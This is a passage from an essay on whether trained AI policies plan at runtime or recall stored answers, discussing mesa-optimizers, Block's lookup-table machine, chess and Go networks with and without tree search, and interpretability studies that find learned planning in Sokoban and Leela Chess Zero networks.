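If chance had instead produced the calculating agent, with its objective, model and search, it would respond to a new payment just as the original does. A strictly historical account of goals implies that this agent has none, which is an odd distinction for someone who wants to predict what it will do next. Under the runtime-search criterion, the agent is an optimizer.

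Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer does depend on its history, though, because a mesa-optimizer has to be a learned model. The swamp calculator is therefore an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer.

History is also good evidence. Coin flips have about a one in a quadrillion chance of producing a correct list of 50 entries, so anybody who finds such a list can be fairly sure that something selected it. Davidson's story sets this evidence aside by assuming a coincidence. Nobody should ignore it in practice, and the history of a real policy is often the best guide to the conditions in which it will work.

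### Evolution does not look ahead

The fourth step of the argument compares training with evolution. The comparison is weakest for training-time planning, because evolution has no model of the world and predicts nothing. A mutation spreads if the animals that carry it happen to leave more descendants. A planner used during training, by contrast, evaluates futures that may never happen.

Gradient descent by itself resembles evolution in that it adjusts weights to reduce the present error without looking ahead. In AlphaZero, the lookahead happens in the tree search that supplies the examples, and in Dreamer 4 it happens in the imagined play. The instinct analogy therefore fits the twin rather well. For a policy that learned from a planner, the analogy describes how the answers got into the weights but omits the planning that produced them.

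Suppose engineers know that a wall will go up between cells 5 and 6 next month, and that the agent will be able to see it. A species or a trial-and-error learner cannot adapt to a wall that has never existed, but a planner can add the wall to its model today and store a second list that sends the agent left whenever it sees a wall. When the wall appears, the agent walks to cell 1 without calculating anything new.

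Hubinger and colleagues attribute people's ability to do things that are new to evolution to optimization in the brain. This is plausible, because evolution could hardly have stored a routine for building computers. But a planner used in training can simulate an event that has never happened and store a good response to it in the policy. When an amortized policy copes with an event that is new to the world, an evaluator therefore has to ask whether the event had already been simulated during training.

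Planning with a faulty model can also produce a policy suited to a world that never existed, whereas an outdated instinct, such as the taste for sugar, suits past conditions. If the model wrongly included a wall between cells 5 and 6, the list would send the agent left from cell 4 for 1 point instead of 7, even though no agent had ever met a wall there.

A defender of inherited planning can use this difference to object to the analogy. It is no surprise that the goose's movement isn't planning, since nobody ever planned it, but somebody or something did plan the policy's moves. To see whether that matters, we need a case in which every response came from foresight but the system giving the responses uses none.

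### Replies that somebody foresaw

Ned Block (1981) described such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that takes part in a typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. After the judge types a first message, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It repeats this after each message from the judge, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour is over. In another version, the programmers store only one reply for each point in the conversation, based on how they imagine a particular person, such as one of their aunts, would respond.

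The machine would hold a sensible conversation on any subject. Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it shows is its programmers' own. He meant the example to refute the view that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly. He held that intelligence also depends on how a system arrives at its responses.

Block's machine is closer to a planner-trained policy than any instinct is. People considered the possible replies, judged them and stored the good ones, and the machine only looks them up. If Block is right, using foresight to make a system does not give the system foresight, so the defender's objection to the goose comparison does not show that a policy inherits planning from its training.

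Critics object that the list could never exist because it would be too large for the physical universe. Block answered that his point was about the concept of intelligence, for which an imaginary machine is enough. His answer is fair, but it means that we cannot use his example to predict what we would find inside a real system that converses well.

Another objection is that Block's reasoning would deny intelligence to every machine, since people program them all. He replied that a machine might have general abilities to learn and solve problems, and reach answers its makers never considered, in which case the intelligence would be its own. AlphaZero with its tree search illustrates this, because its programmers wrote the search but did not foresee the moves.

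In *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2014) raised a more troublesome objection. Suppose the replies come from engineers' working computational model of a mind, rather than from people thinking them up. An automatic procedure rewrites the program step by step, without changing its responses, until only a giant table is left. The table is then a faster version of the original program, and McDermott argued that we should be willing to grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

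The corridor list could arise in the same way, as a faster version of the calculating agent. But rewriting a program so that it gives the same responses can remove the process that produced them. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, may replace "2 + 3" with "5", and the finished program then prints the same number without adding. McDermott may be right about "intelligent" because the word is vague. But "planning", in the sense of comparing possible futures before acting, names a process much as "adding" does, and rewriting the agent as a list removes that process.

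Block's machine also differs from most amortized policies in that his programmers approved every line it could type. A network trained on a planner's solutions has seen only a sample of situations and has to generalize to the rest. Block's verdict does not cover the network's answers outside that sample, because the verdict depends on the replies having been worked out beforehand. The network might produce those answers by following a simple regularity, such as "go right when the payment is low", or by running a search that it learned.

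### Drives settled in advance, plans made now

People use both stored answers and planning in a single decision. A hungry person may compare several ways of getting lunch, but did not reason out that eating is worth doing. The analogy with animals is therefore also too simple if it includes only animals that carry stored answers and animals that plan.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this arrangement under the heading "proxy choice as pre-computation". They write the relation between the two levels of optimization as

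θ⋆ = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the set of parameters that the base optimizer sets, O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa is the mesa-objective. The second formula assumes that the model finds the best policy π for its own objective. The base optimizer scores only the resulting policy, not O_mesa.

A proxy is something that tends to go with the real objective and is easier to aim for. For early humans, food, company and the avoidance of pain were proxies for survival and reproduction. If people had cared directly about spreading their genes, they would have had to work out that eating and cooperating serve that end. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who would have to realise that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it could see why it should avoid doing so. Early humans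 would also have needed an inborn model of DNA, because they could not learn from their senses that it exists. A child needs no such model to avoid pain, because it feels pain directly.

Evolution thus did part of the calculation in advance and left the rest to the brain. This helps only if the link between the proxy and the objective is fairly stable. But even an imperfect proxy can help if it leaves the planner more computation to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that complex environments favour proxies, since there is more work to save and more proxies to choose from.

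In the corridor, suppose a lamp hangs over cell 7 throughout training, and one agent plans the shortest route to the lamp. It does not have to know the payments or compare the two ends, yet it moves exactly as the calculating agent does. Three changes to the corridor then separate it from the others. The table shows what each agent earns when it starts in cell 4, if the calculating agent's model includes the new payments and the lamp agent can see the lamp:

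| Change after training | Table agent | Lamp agent | Calculating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp moves to cell 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| The two payments change places | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| The lamp and the payments both change places | 1 | 7 | 7 |

In the first row, the lamp agent does worse than an agent that cannot plan, because it plans a good route to the wrong end. In the last row, planning helps it, because the lamp and the higher payment have moved together.

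The lamp agent meets the runtime-search criterion if it compares routes, even though training fixed its objective. Anyone judging whether an agent plans therefore needs to know what training fixed. It fixed the table agent's moves, but for the lamp agent it fixed the objective and left the moves open.

A programmed search can divide the work in the same way. AlphaZero's network makes a judgement about who will win, which comes from training as a dislike of pain comes from evolution. The tree search then uses that judgement to compare possible moves in the current position.

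## Estimating how much planning a policy can store

How well AlphaZero would play without its tree search depends on how much planning its network can store. Estimating how much a policy can store can also help in looking for a hidden planner without inspecting its internals. If a policy acts well in far more situations than it could have stored answers for, it must compute some of those answers when it acts. That computation may not be planning, because there are other ways to compute a good action.

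### A corridor with changing prizes

Suppose the prize at each end of the corridor can take any of 20 values and the agent can see both. A table then needs an entry for each combination of cell and prize values, so it grows from 5 entries to 5 × 20 × 20 = 2,000. If the penalty for each step can also take 20 values, the table needs 40,000 entries. The calculating agent's code stays the same length, because only its inputs have changed.

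A policy that got all 2,000 cases right but had room for only 100 entries could not be a table. It need not be a planner either, since it might use a threshold, like the earlier policy that read one changing payment. Let *a* be the prize in cell 1 and *b* the prize in cell 7, with each step costing 1 point again. From cell *k*, going right is worth *b* − (7 − *k*) and going left is worth *a* − (*k* − 1), so going right is better whenever

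b − a + 2k > 8

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A single neuron can store this rule in four numbers. A learner could find suitable numbers from a modest sample of the 2,000 cases and then answer most of the unseen cases correctly.

### Universal plans

In the late 1980s, researchers argued about the growth of such tables. Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans" in 1987 for robots in unpredictable surroundings. A planner works out beforehand how the robot should respond to every situation it might meet on the way to its goal, so the robot only has to recognise its situation and respond. If somebody knocks a block out of its gripper, it can carry on without making a new plan.

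Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 with an article called "Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". He objected that the plans become impossibly large. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can meet 2ⁿ situations, which is about a million for 20 sensors and about 10¹⁵ for 50. A clever encoding does not help in general. With two possible responses to each situation, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. Descriptions of *B* bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power *B* plans, so most plans need about 2ⁿ bits, as many as a table listing the response to every situation.

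David Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program that solved one of Ginsberg's example problems, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Blockhead didn't need a response for every arrangement of the blocks, because its rules referred only to the few blocks it was attending to. Schoppers also replied, defending his plans as caches of results that a planner has already worked out.

Ginsberg's count is correct, but most of the plans it covers are arbitrary lists of responses that nobody would want. Any plan that a short planner produces has a short description, consisting of the planner's code, world model and goal, but using that description means running the planner. An amortized policy needs another description that is both short and quick to use, like the neuron's rule in the corridor, and counting plans cannot show whether one exists.

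### Why a network is not a table

Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, so it is a good test of what a network can do instead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on evaluations from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which a single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 8,864 days to compute.

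The largest network has 270 million parameters, which hold only 8.6 billion bits even at 32 bits each. Its training data contains about 15.3 billion estimates. Each falls into one of 128 bins, which takes 7 bits to record, so together they take about 107 billion bits. The network therefore could not have stored a plain copy of its training data. A copy would have been of little use anyway, because only 14.7% of the positions in the test games and 1.33% of those in the test puzzles also occurred in training. Most of the repeated game positions came from the opening. The network still solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

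Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorization cannot explain this, and that a large network can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is true of the evaluation's results, but the network may reach them by quite different steps, just as the neuron in the corridor gives a planner's answers without tracing routes.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far such a network generalizes. They trained one of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing all positions of certain kinds from the training data, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. On puzzles of the removed kinds, the network chose Stockfish's first move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on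 ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to four rooks and 15 knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% were Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among its top ten.

A plain table would have had no entry for any of these boards, so the network was computing its moves. Those moves were good on slightly unusual boards and poor on very strange ones. Heuristics from ordinary games would probably fail this way, but so would an internal search that relied on heuristics to judge positions.

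### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out, because a short search procedure can replace a long lookup table. Training generally favours simple solutions, and a network of limited size has to compress what it learns to perform better. These pressures should favour search most in games such as chess, shogi and Go, where a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in a vast number of positions. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression, since the noise has no regularities to exploit.

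In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov replied that gradient descent does not strongly favour short programs. The shortest program for a task is often a search, but only because program length doesn't measure running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The code is tiny, but a list of ten different items needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

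A network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines a budget of 50 sequential steps, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. A search would use some of those 5 billion operations, which could otherwise go into better heuristics. It would save no memory, because the network has the same number of weights whatever they encode.

One reader defended a version of the compression argument, suggesting that simple behaviours correspond to more settings of the weights than complicated ones do, so training from a random start is more likely to reach them. Vendrov thought that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that these need not have short descriptions. They did not settle the matter. Even if the reader is right that training favours simple behaviour, the simplest behaviour that works may be a rule like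 the neuron's.

Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. A reader of Hubinger and colleagues' post proposed a purer case, a game built on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. The player starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds "A" or "B" to the string and replaces the result with its scrambled form. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices win, and nobody knows a shortcut for telling which. Random play therefore wins half the time, while a player that tests sequences before moving finds a winning one after about two attempts.

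This game has 2²⁵⁶ possible starting strings, too many for any table to cover. The same reader also described a two-player version that always starts from an empty string. It has only 1,023 positions where a player must move, so a small table could hold perfect play. The scrambling rules are equally hard to predict in both versions, and only the variety of starting positions in the first rules out a table.

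Part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. The alignment researcher John Wentworth meant any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution, including the way people work through subproblems and analogies while evaluating few complete solutions. Vendrov objected that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations directly. Vendrov's sense is closer to the runtime-search criterion, but the pressure to compress is a better argument for search in Wentworth's sense.

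Vendrov was less sure about policies that learn from a planner. He expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search on its own, but because it learns to imitate the outcome of a search, he thought it might go wrong in similar ways in new situations. If so, a policy trained with planning could have some of a planner's faults even if it does not search.

### Taking the search away

Researchers can measure how much of a planner's strength is stored in its trained network by removing the search and testing the network alone. David Silver and colleagues did this in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by the method that AlphaZero later used for other games. They used Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. The full player was rated 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that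 beat the European champion in 2015 using search.

Ruoss and colleagues ran similar comparisons for chess with a version of AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. A more recent case comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), whose program trained on a small computing budget. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the gap within each row means anything:

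| Player | Network alone | With tree search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess), 400 simulations per move | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| The 2026 program (chess), 100,000 searches per move | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Of the four networks, Leela's comes closest to the strength of its full player, but it would still be expected to score only about 4 points in 100 games against that player. The gap also depends on how much search the full player uses. In the 2026 program, additional search helped less as the total grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 rating points.

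The results are quite different outside board games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of search in MuZero: computing the policy's training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final evaluation. It tests the combinations on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. On its scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%.

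| Uses of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, with one step of lookahead for the training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both, and actions in the evaluation | 100% |

A policy that trained with search but acted without it thus kept about nine-tenths of the full score. Search during evaluation helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Planning during training had made a large difference to the policies, but for most of these tasks a network could store nearly everything the planner contributed.

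These figures are for the conditions in which the agents trained. To test whether search matters more in new conditions, Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. With the learned world model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and beyond that the scores fell sharply. Search helped somewhat more with an exact simulator, but the agents still did much worse than they could have by training directly on the new mazes. The search relied on the network's stored estimates of which moves to explore and how good they were, and those estimates did not transfer well to the new mazes. This weakens the claim that runtime search by itself makes an agent competent in unfamiliar situations.

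### Chess without a tree search

The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament among programs it scored 2,299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move scored 2,711. The transformer's tournament rating was about level with Leela's policy network and well below both players that used tree search, including the full AlphaZero.

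The word "searchless" needs qualification. The network rates one move at a time, and ordinary code runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) counts this as a search one step deep, and reports that it beats networks that name a move directly. In games on Lichess, the program also used Stockfish's search, but only when the network rated all of its top five moves at least 99% likely to win. Without Stockfish, it tended to waver between these moves.

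In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games Leela had played against itself using search. The network chooses a move after a single evaluation, without looping over the legal moves. It scored 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the 2024 network on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. An older Leela network of about the same size but with a different internal layout scored 2,096. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how much planning a network can store.

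Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that imitating a search is not the best way to train a policy to play without one. The move a search prefers may not be the best for a player that cannot search on the next move, and a weaker player also reaches positions that were rare in the training games. They trained Monroe and colleagues' network for about 2,000 more steps on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. A copy trained only on puzzles gained more on puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in play, so puzzle accuracy is not a reliable measure of how well a policy plays.

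Miłosz and colleagues also avoid calling these networks "grandmasters", because the high ratings come from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks at slow tournament pace. The only record they found outside online play is a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes it as five wins for a Leela network over a player rated above 2,100. The strongest chess programs still search, and better stored judgement can improve that search. The full Leela engine gained more than 100 points when Monroe and colleagues put their network into it.

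### The guess about chess

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues doubted that stored heuristics alone could produce strong chess. They guessed that a DQN agent, which uses a network to estimate the value of each action and learns from rewards, would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally to play chess well. A reader of the post objected that with enough time and memory, the agent could become a lookup table. A co-author then added a footnote limiting the guess to "reasonable computational constraints".

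The two also disagreed about realistic networks. The author believed that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, one rank below grandmaster. The author suspected that its network already did some searching and would have to do more to match AlphaZero with the tree search. The reader expected that a larger network with the same training could rely on heuristics and would no longer need anything like a tree search.

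Networks now play chess well without a programmed tree search, but this does not show who was right, because their weights could still contain a learned search. There is some evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's networks. The 2024 transformer is also an imperfect test of the guess, because it learned from evaluations produced by Stockfish's search, whereas a DQN agent would have had to learn from wins and losses.

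The amount of computation in one network evaluation limits what search the network could do internally. A player that makes 400 simulations runs its network hundreds of times before a move, and one evaluation cannot contain hundreds of evaluations of the same quality. It could contain a much smaller search that judged positions crudely.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters the same, since more layers would leave room for more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell to 79.5% with thirty-two. The improvement up to sixteen layers is what one would expect if the network used its layers to look ahead, but it could also come from heuristics that build on one another from layer to layer, for example by first finding which pieces are under attack and then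 which of them lack a defender.

The network's mistakes are ambiguous too. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, and nothing guaranteed that it would stay on that line at the next move. A policy with no plan might play this way, but so might a network that searched perfectly for the highest-value moves, because the training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, however long it took.

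## Testing whether a policy computes or recalls

The chess networks' strength and mistakes fit a learned search about as well as they fit stored heuristics. Ordinary play often can't show whether a policy computes its answers or recalls them, so a judge has to create situations in which the two kinds of policy would act differently. The first step is to change the task, because this requires no access to the policy's internals. If the policy adapts, the judge has to check whether it replanned between the change and the test. Examining the network itself comes last because it takes much more work.

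### Removing a prize

Suppose we remove the 10-point prize from cell 7 of the original corridor. From cell 4, leaving on the left now earns 4 − 3 = 1, and leaving on the right earns 0 − 3 = −3. A calculating agent whose model includes the change turns left. The table agent still finds "right" in its list, so it goes right and earns −3. The test would not distinguish the two agents from cell 6, where both exits are now worth −1 and either move is correct.

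Turning left does not prove that an agent planned, because a table that also takes the prizes as input may already hold the answer from its training. The tester therefore has to change something that stayed the same throughout training. One option is to put the prize back and reverse the controls, so that the command "right" moves the agent left. The table shows what four agents earn from cell 4 in each test:

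| Agent | Prize removed from cell 7 | Controls reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating agent with an updated model | 1 | 7 |
| Calculating agent with the old model | −3 | 1 |
| Table with an entry for each cell | −3 | 1 |
| Table with an entry for each cell and pair of prizes | 1 | 1 |

A planner with an outdated model earns the same reward as the simple table, so failing the test does not prove that a policy is recalling. The tester has to make sure that the policy can observe the change and update its model to match. Zhao describes another way planners can fail, in which many planning agents set themselves intermediate targets and then pursue ones that are impossible to reach. Various kinds of planning agent performed significantly better after learning to reject such targets.

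One success with reversed controls is not decisive either, since training might have included them. Combinations of changes are harder to cover in training. If ten features of a task can each be normal or changed, the task has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and a tester can choose one that never occurred in training. A policy that succeeds on that version probably did not look up a stored case, though it may still have applied a general rule that fits.

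### Devaluing a reward

Psychologists use a version of this test, called outcome devaluation, on animals. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Then, away from the lever, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, until it refused that food. Finally they gave the rats the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to avoid the lever's food pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

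Because the lever no longer delivered food, the rats could not have learned from fresh experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The group that avoided the free food shows that illness alone did not explain the difference. The rats' pressing must have depended on knowing which food it produced, and a mere habit of pressing does not include that knowledge.

Longer training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats adjusted after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. A policy might likewise pass the test in rare situations and fail it in familiar ones, so a judge should test both.

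Devaluation shows that an animal uses knowledge of an outcome, but not that it compares several outcomes. A rat might press a lever less eagerly just because pressing reminds it of a food it dislikes.

### Two planning styles after a change

Engineers can build one agent that plans at decision time and another that plans in the background, then change the task for both. Alver and Precup did this in small grid worlds where an agent has to find its way to a goal.

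Their first pair of agents kept values and models in tables. The decision-time agent did a limited lookahead, trying each action in its model, following a fixed policy from there on, and taking the action with the best average result. The background agent, a version of Dyna, replanned until its values stopped changing. Both started with a misleading model and corrected it from experience. The decision-time agent did better than the background agent at first and worse later, and this pattern repeated after the goal moved, which happened after 25 episodes.

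Alver and Precup attribute the difference to how much each agent planned, not when it planned. Thorough planning gives a better policy than a small improvement would when the model is roughly right, but it can give a worse one when the model is badly wrong.

The second pair used neural networks, and the decision-time agent now ran a proper search. In one experiment, the agents moved from training grids to test grids that looked different. The background agent adapted more slowly because its model kept generating experience that resembled the old grids. In another experiment, the agents could not learn in the test grids, and the decision-time agent did significantly better at every level of difficulty.

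Only that last experiment separates computing from recalling, because in the others both agents kept learning after the change. It supports the view that runtime search helps in unfamiliar conditions, although Hamrick and colleagues found much less benefit in new Pac-Man mazes. The first pair shows the risk of judging by scores alone, since the decision-time agent computed every action and still did worse than an agent that only looked up stored values.

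### Ruling out replanning before the test

An agent that consults stored values can also pass a changed-prize test if it has time to revise them. For cell 4 of the corridor, a Dyna agent has stored a value of 7 for stepping right and 5 for stepping left. Suppose a tester removes the prize from cell 7 and puts the agent in cell 6. The agent steps right, receives −1 and corrects its model. If the tester puts it back in cell 4 before it has revised the values for that cell, it still compares 7 with 5 and goes right.

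Now suppose that, during a pause, the agent repeatedly recalculates all ten of its stored numbers, each time using the numbers from the previous pass. In cell 4, the number for stepping right stays higher for two passes, and the two numbers are equal for the next six. From the ninth pass on, stepping left is worth 1 and stepping right −1. If the tester returns the agent to cell 4 after this pause, it goes left at once. The agent makes no prediction when it chooses, even though it looks like a planner.

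People seem to do something similar. In four experiments published in 2014, Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto taught participants a task with two stages of choices. Participants then learned new rewards for the second stage without going through the first, and finally made the first choice again. Many changed it to suit the new rewards. They were less likely to do so if they had performed a distracting task while learning the new rewards, but a short rest before the final choice helped to reverse this effect. The rest should have made little difference if people had worked out the answer only when they chose. Gershman and his colleagues concluded that stored values control the choice, and that people use a model of the task to train these values by replaying and simulating experience, as in Dyna.

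Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for replay directly in a brain-scanning study published in 2018. Their participants also had to combine new payments with earlier knowledge, and they had periods of rest before choosing. Those whose brain activity showed stronger signs of replay during rest tended to make better choices afterwards. This is a correlation, and it doesn't rule out some planning at the moment of choice, but it makes devaluation tests hard to interpret when there is a long gap before the choice.

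The control is easier with an artificial policy. A tester can freeze the weights, clear the memory, introduce the change and record the first action. If the action is right, the policy either computed it from what it had just observed or recalled an answer it already had for that input. A network with memory can revise a plan during a pause while its weights stay fixed, but this is computation at runtime about its current situation.

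### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban agent

When a policy's behaviour is consistent with both computing and recalling, researchers can examine what the network does between an observation and an action, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million steps on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes, and its training procedure included no planning. Its network has three layers with a memory and goes through them three times before each move.

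The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe took 32 numbers as input and chose among five answers (the four directions and "never"), so it had only 32 × 5 = 160 weights and could hardly solve a puzzle by itself. These probes did far better than similar ones that took the board as input instead of the network's activity.

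Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes also change while the agent works. In one level, a short route appeared, proved to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it intended for a box. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Keeping the agent still for five steps made the routes match its later behaviour more closely. Extra thinking time also helps such agents solve more levels, which is another sign of planning.

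To find out whether these routes influence the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Normally the agent takes the short way. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long way, compared with a control that added random patterns:

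| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe's pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the agent forms plans and that the plans influence its actions, two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. The evidence was weaker for the third condition, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. It consisted mainly of examples in which a bad route disappeared, and those examples do not show what removed it.

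### Following the plan through the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of that mechanism in another network of the same design. The network's memory consists of channels, each with one number per square of the board. Many channels each stand for a direction, and a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in that direction. The researchers could therefore read the plan directly from these "path channels", without a probe.

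Erasing the information that all 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the difference does not come only from the number of channels.

The network builds and prunes its routes in four steps:

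1. The first layers mark short pieces of route next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. These weights contain part of a learned world model, since they encode where a move in each direction leads.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
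4. Where two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers wins.

The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route started slightly ahead and soon eliminated the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active. This result is much better evidence of a choice between alternatives than a correct prediction of the agent's next moves would be. They also found the main components in four other networks they trained separately.

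Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The evidence that it learned to search is strong, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. The numbers in the path channels rank routes, and targets raise them while obstacles lower them, much as they would an estimate of future reward. But the numbers do not reflect a route's length, even though the game deducts 0.1 points for every step. The network usually prefers shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes. It seems reasonable to call the network a planner with some confidence, and also a mesa-optimizer, though with a reservation about whether it explicitly represents an objective.

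### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban agent learned to plan without a planner to learn from. The network of Leela Chess Zero was instead trained to imitate the results of tree searches guided by an earlier model, which leaves open whether the network itself plans. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the engine's tree search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They counted moves by both sides, so Leela plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

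The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. In the first experiment, the researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the solution no longer worked, then copied one square's activity from the altered run into the original run. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough that a 50% probability would fall to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role had less than a third of that effect.

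The second experiment was on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of particular pieces. Blocking them from carrying information about the effects of the third move was tested only on puzzles with longer solutions, and it made as large a difference in 60% of them.

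Finally, a probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. These experiments show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose its current one. The experiments used difficult puzzles that the network solved, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

### Why a future move is not yet a comparison

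A probe can successfully predict where an agent will go even if the agent doesn't represent its future position. When the table agent is in cell 4, its fixed policy will take it to cell 6 two steps later. A probe that reads the cell number could predict this by adding 2, although the agent contains no representation of cell 6 and never considers going there. This is why Bush and colleagues compared their probes with others that read only the board, and why Jenner and colleagues also altered the network's activity.

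Even if a future move affects the network's choice, the network might represent only one line of play. A familiar position could activate a whole combination at once, much as a chess player remembers a standard sacrifice, or the network could follow one promising line to check that it works. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and reserve "search" for comparing different lines, which they did not test.

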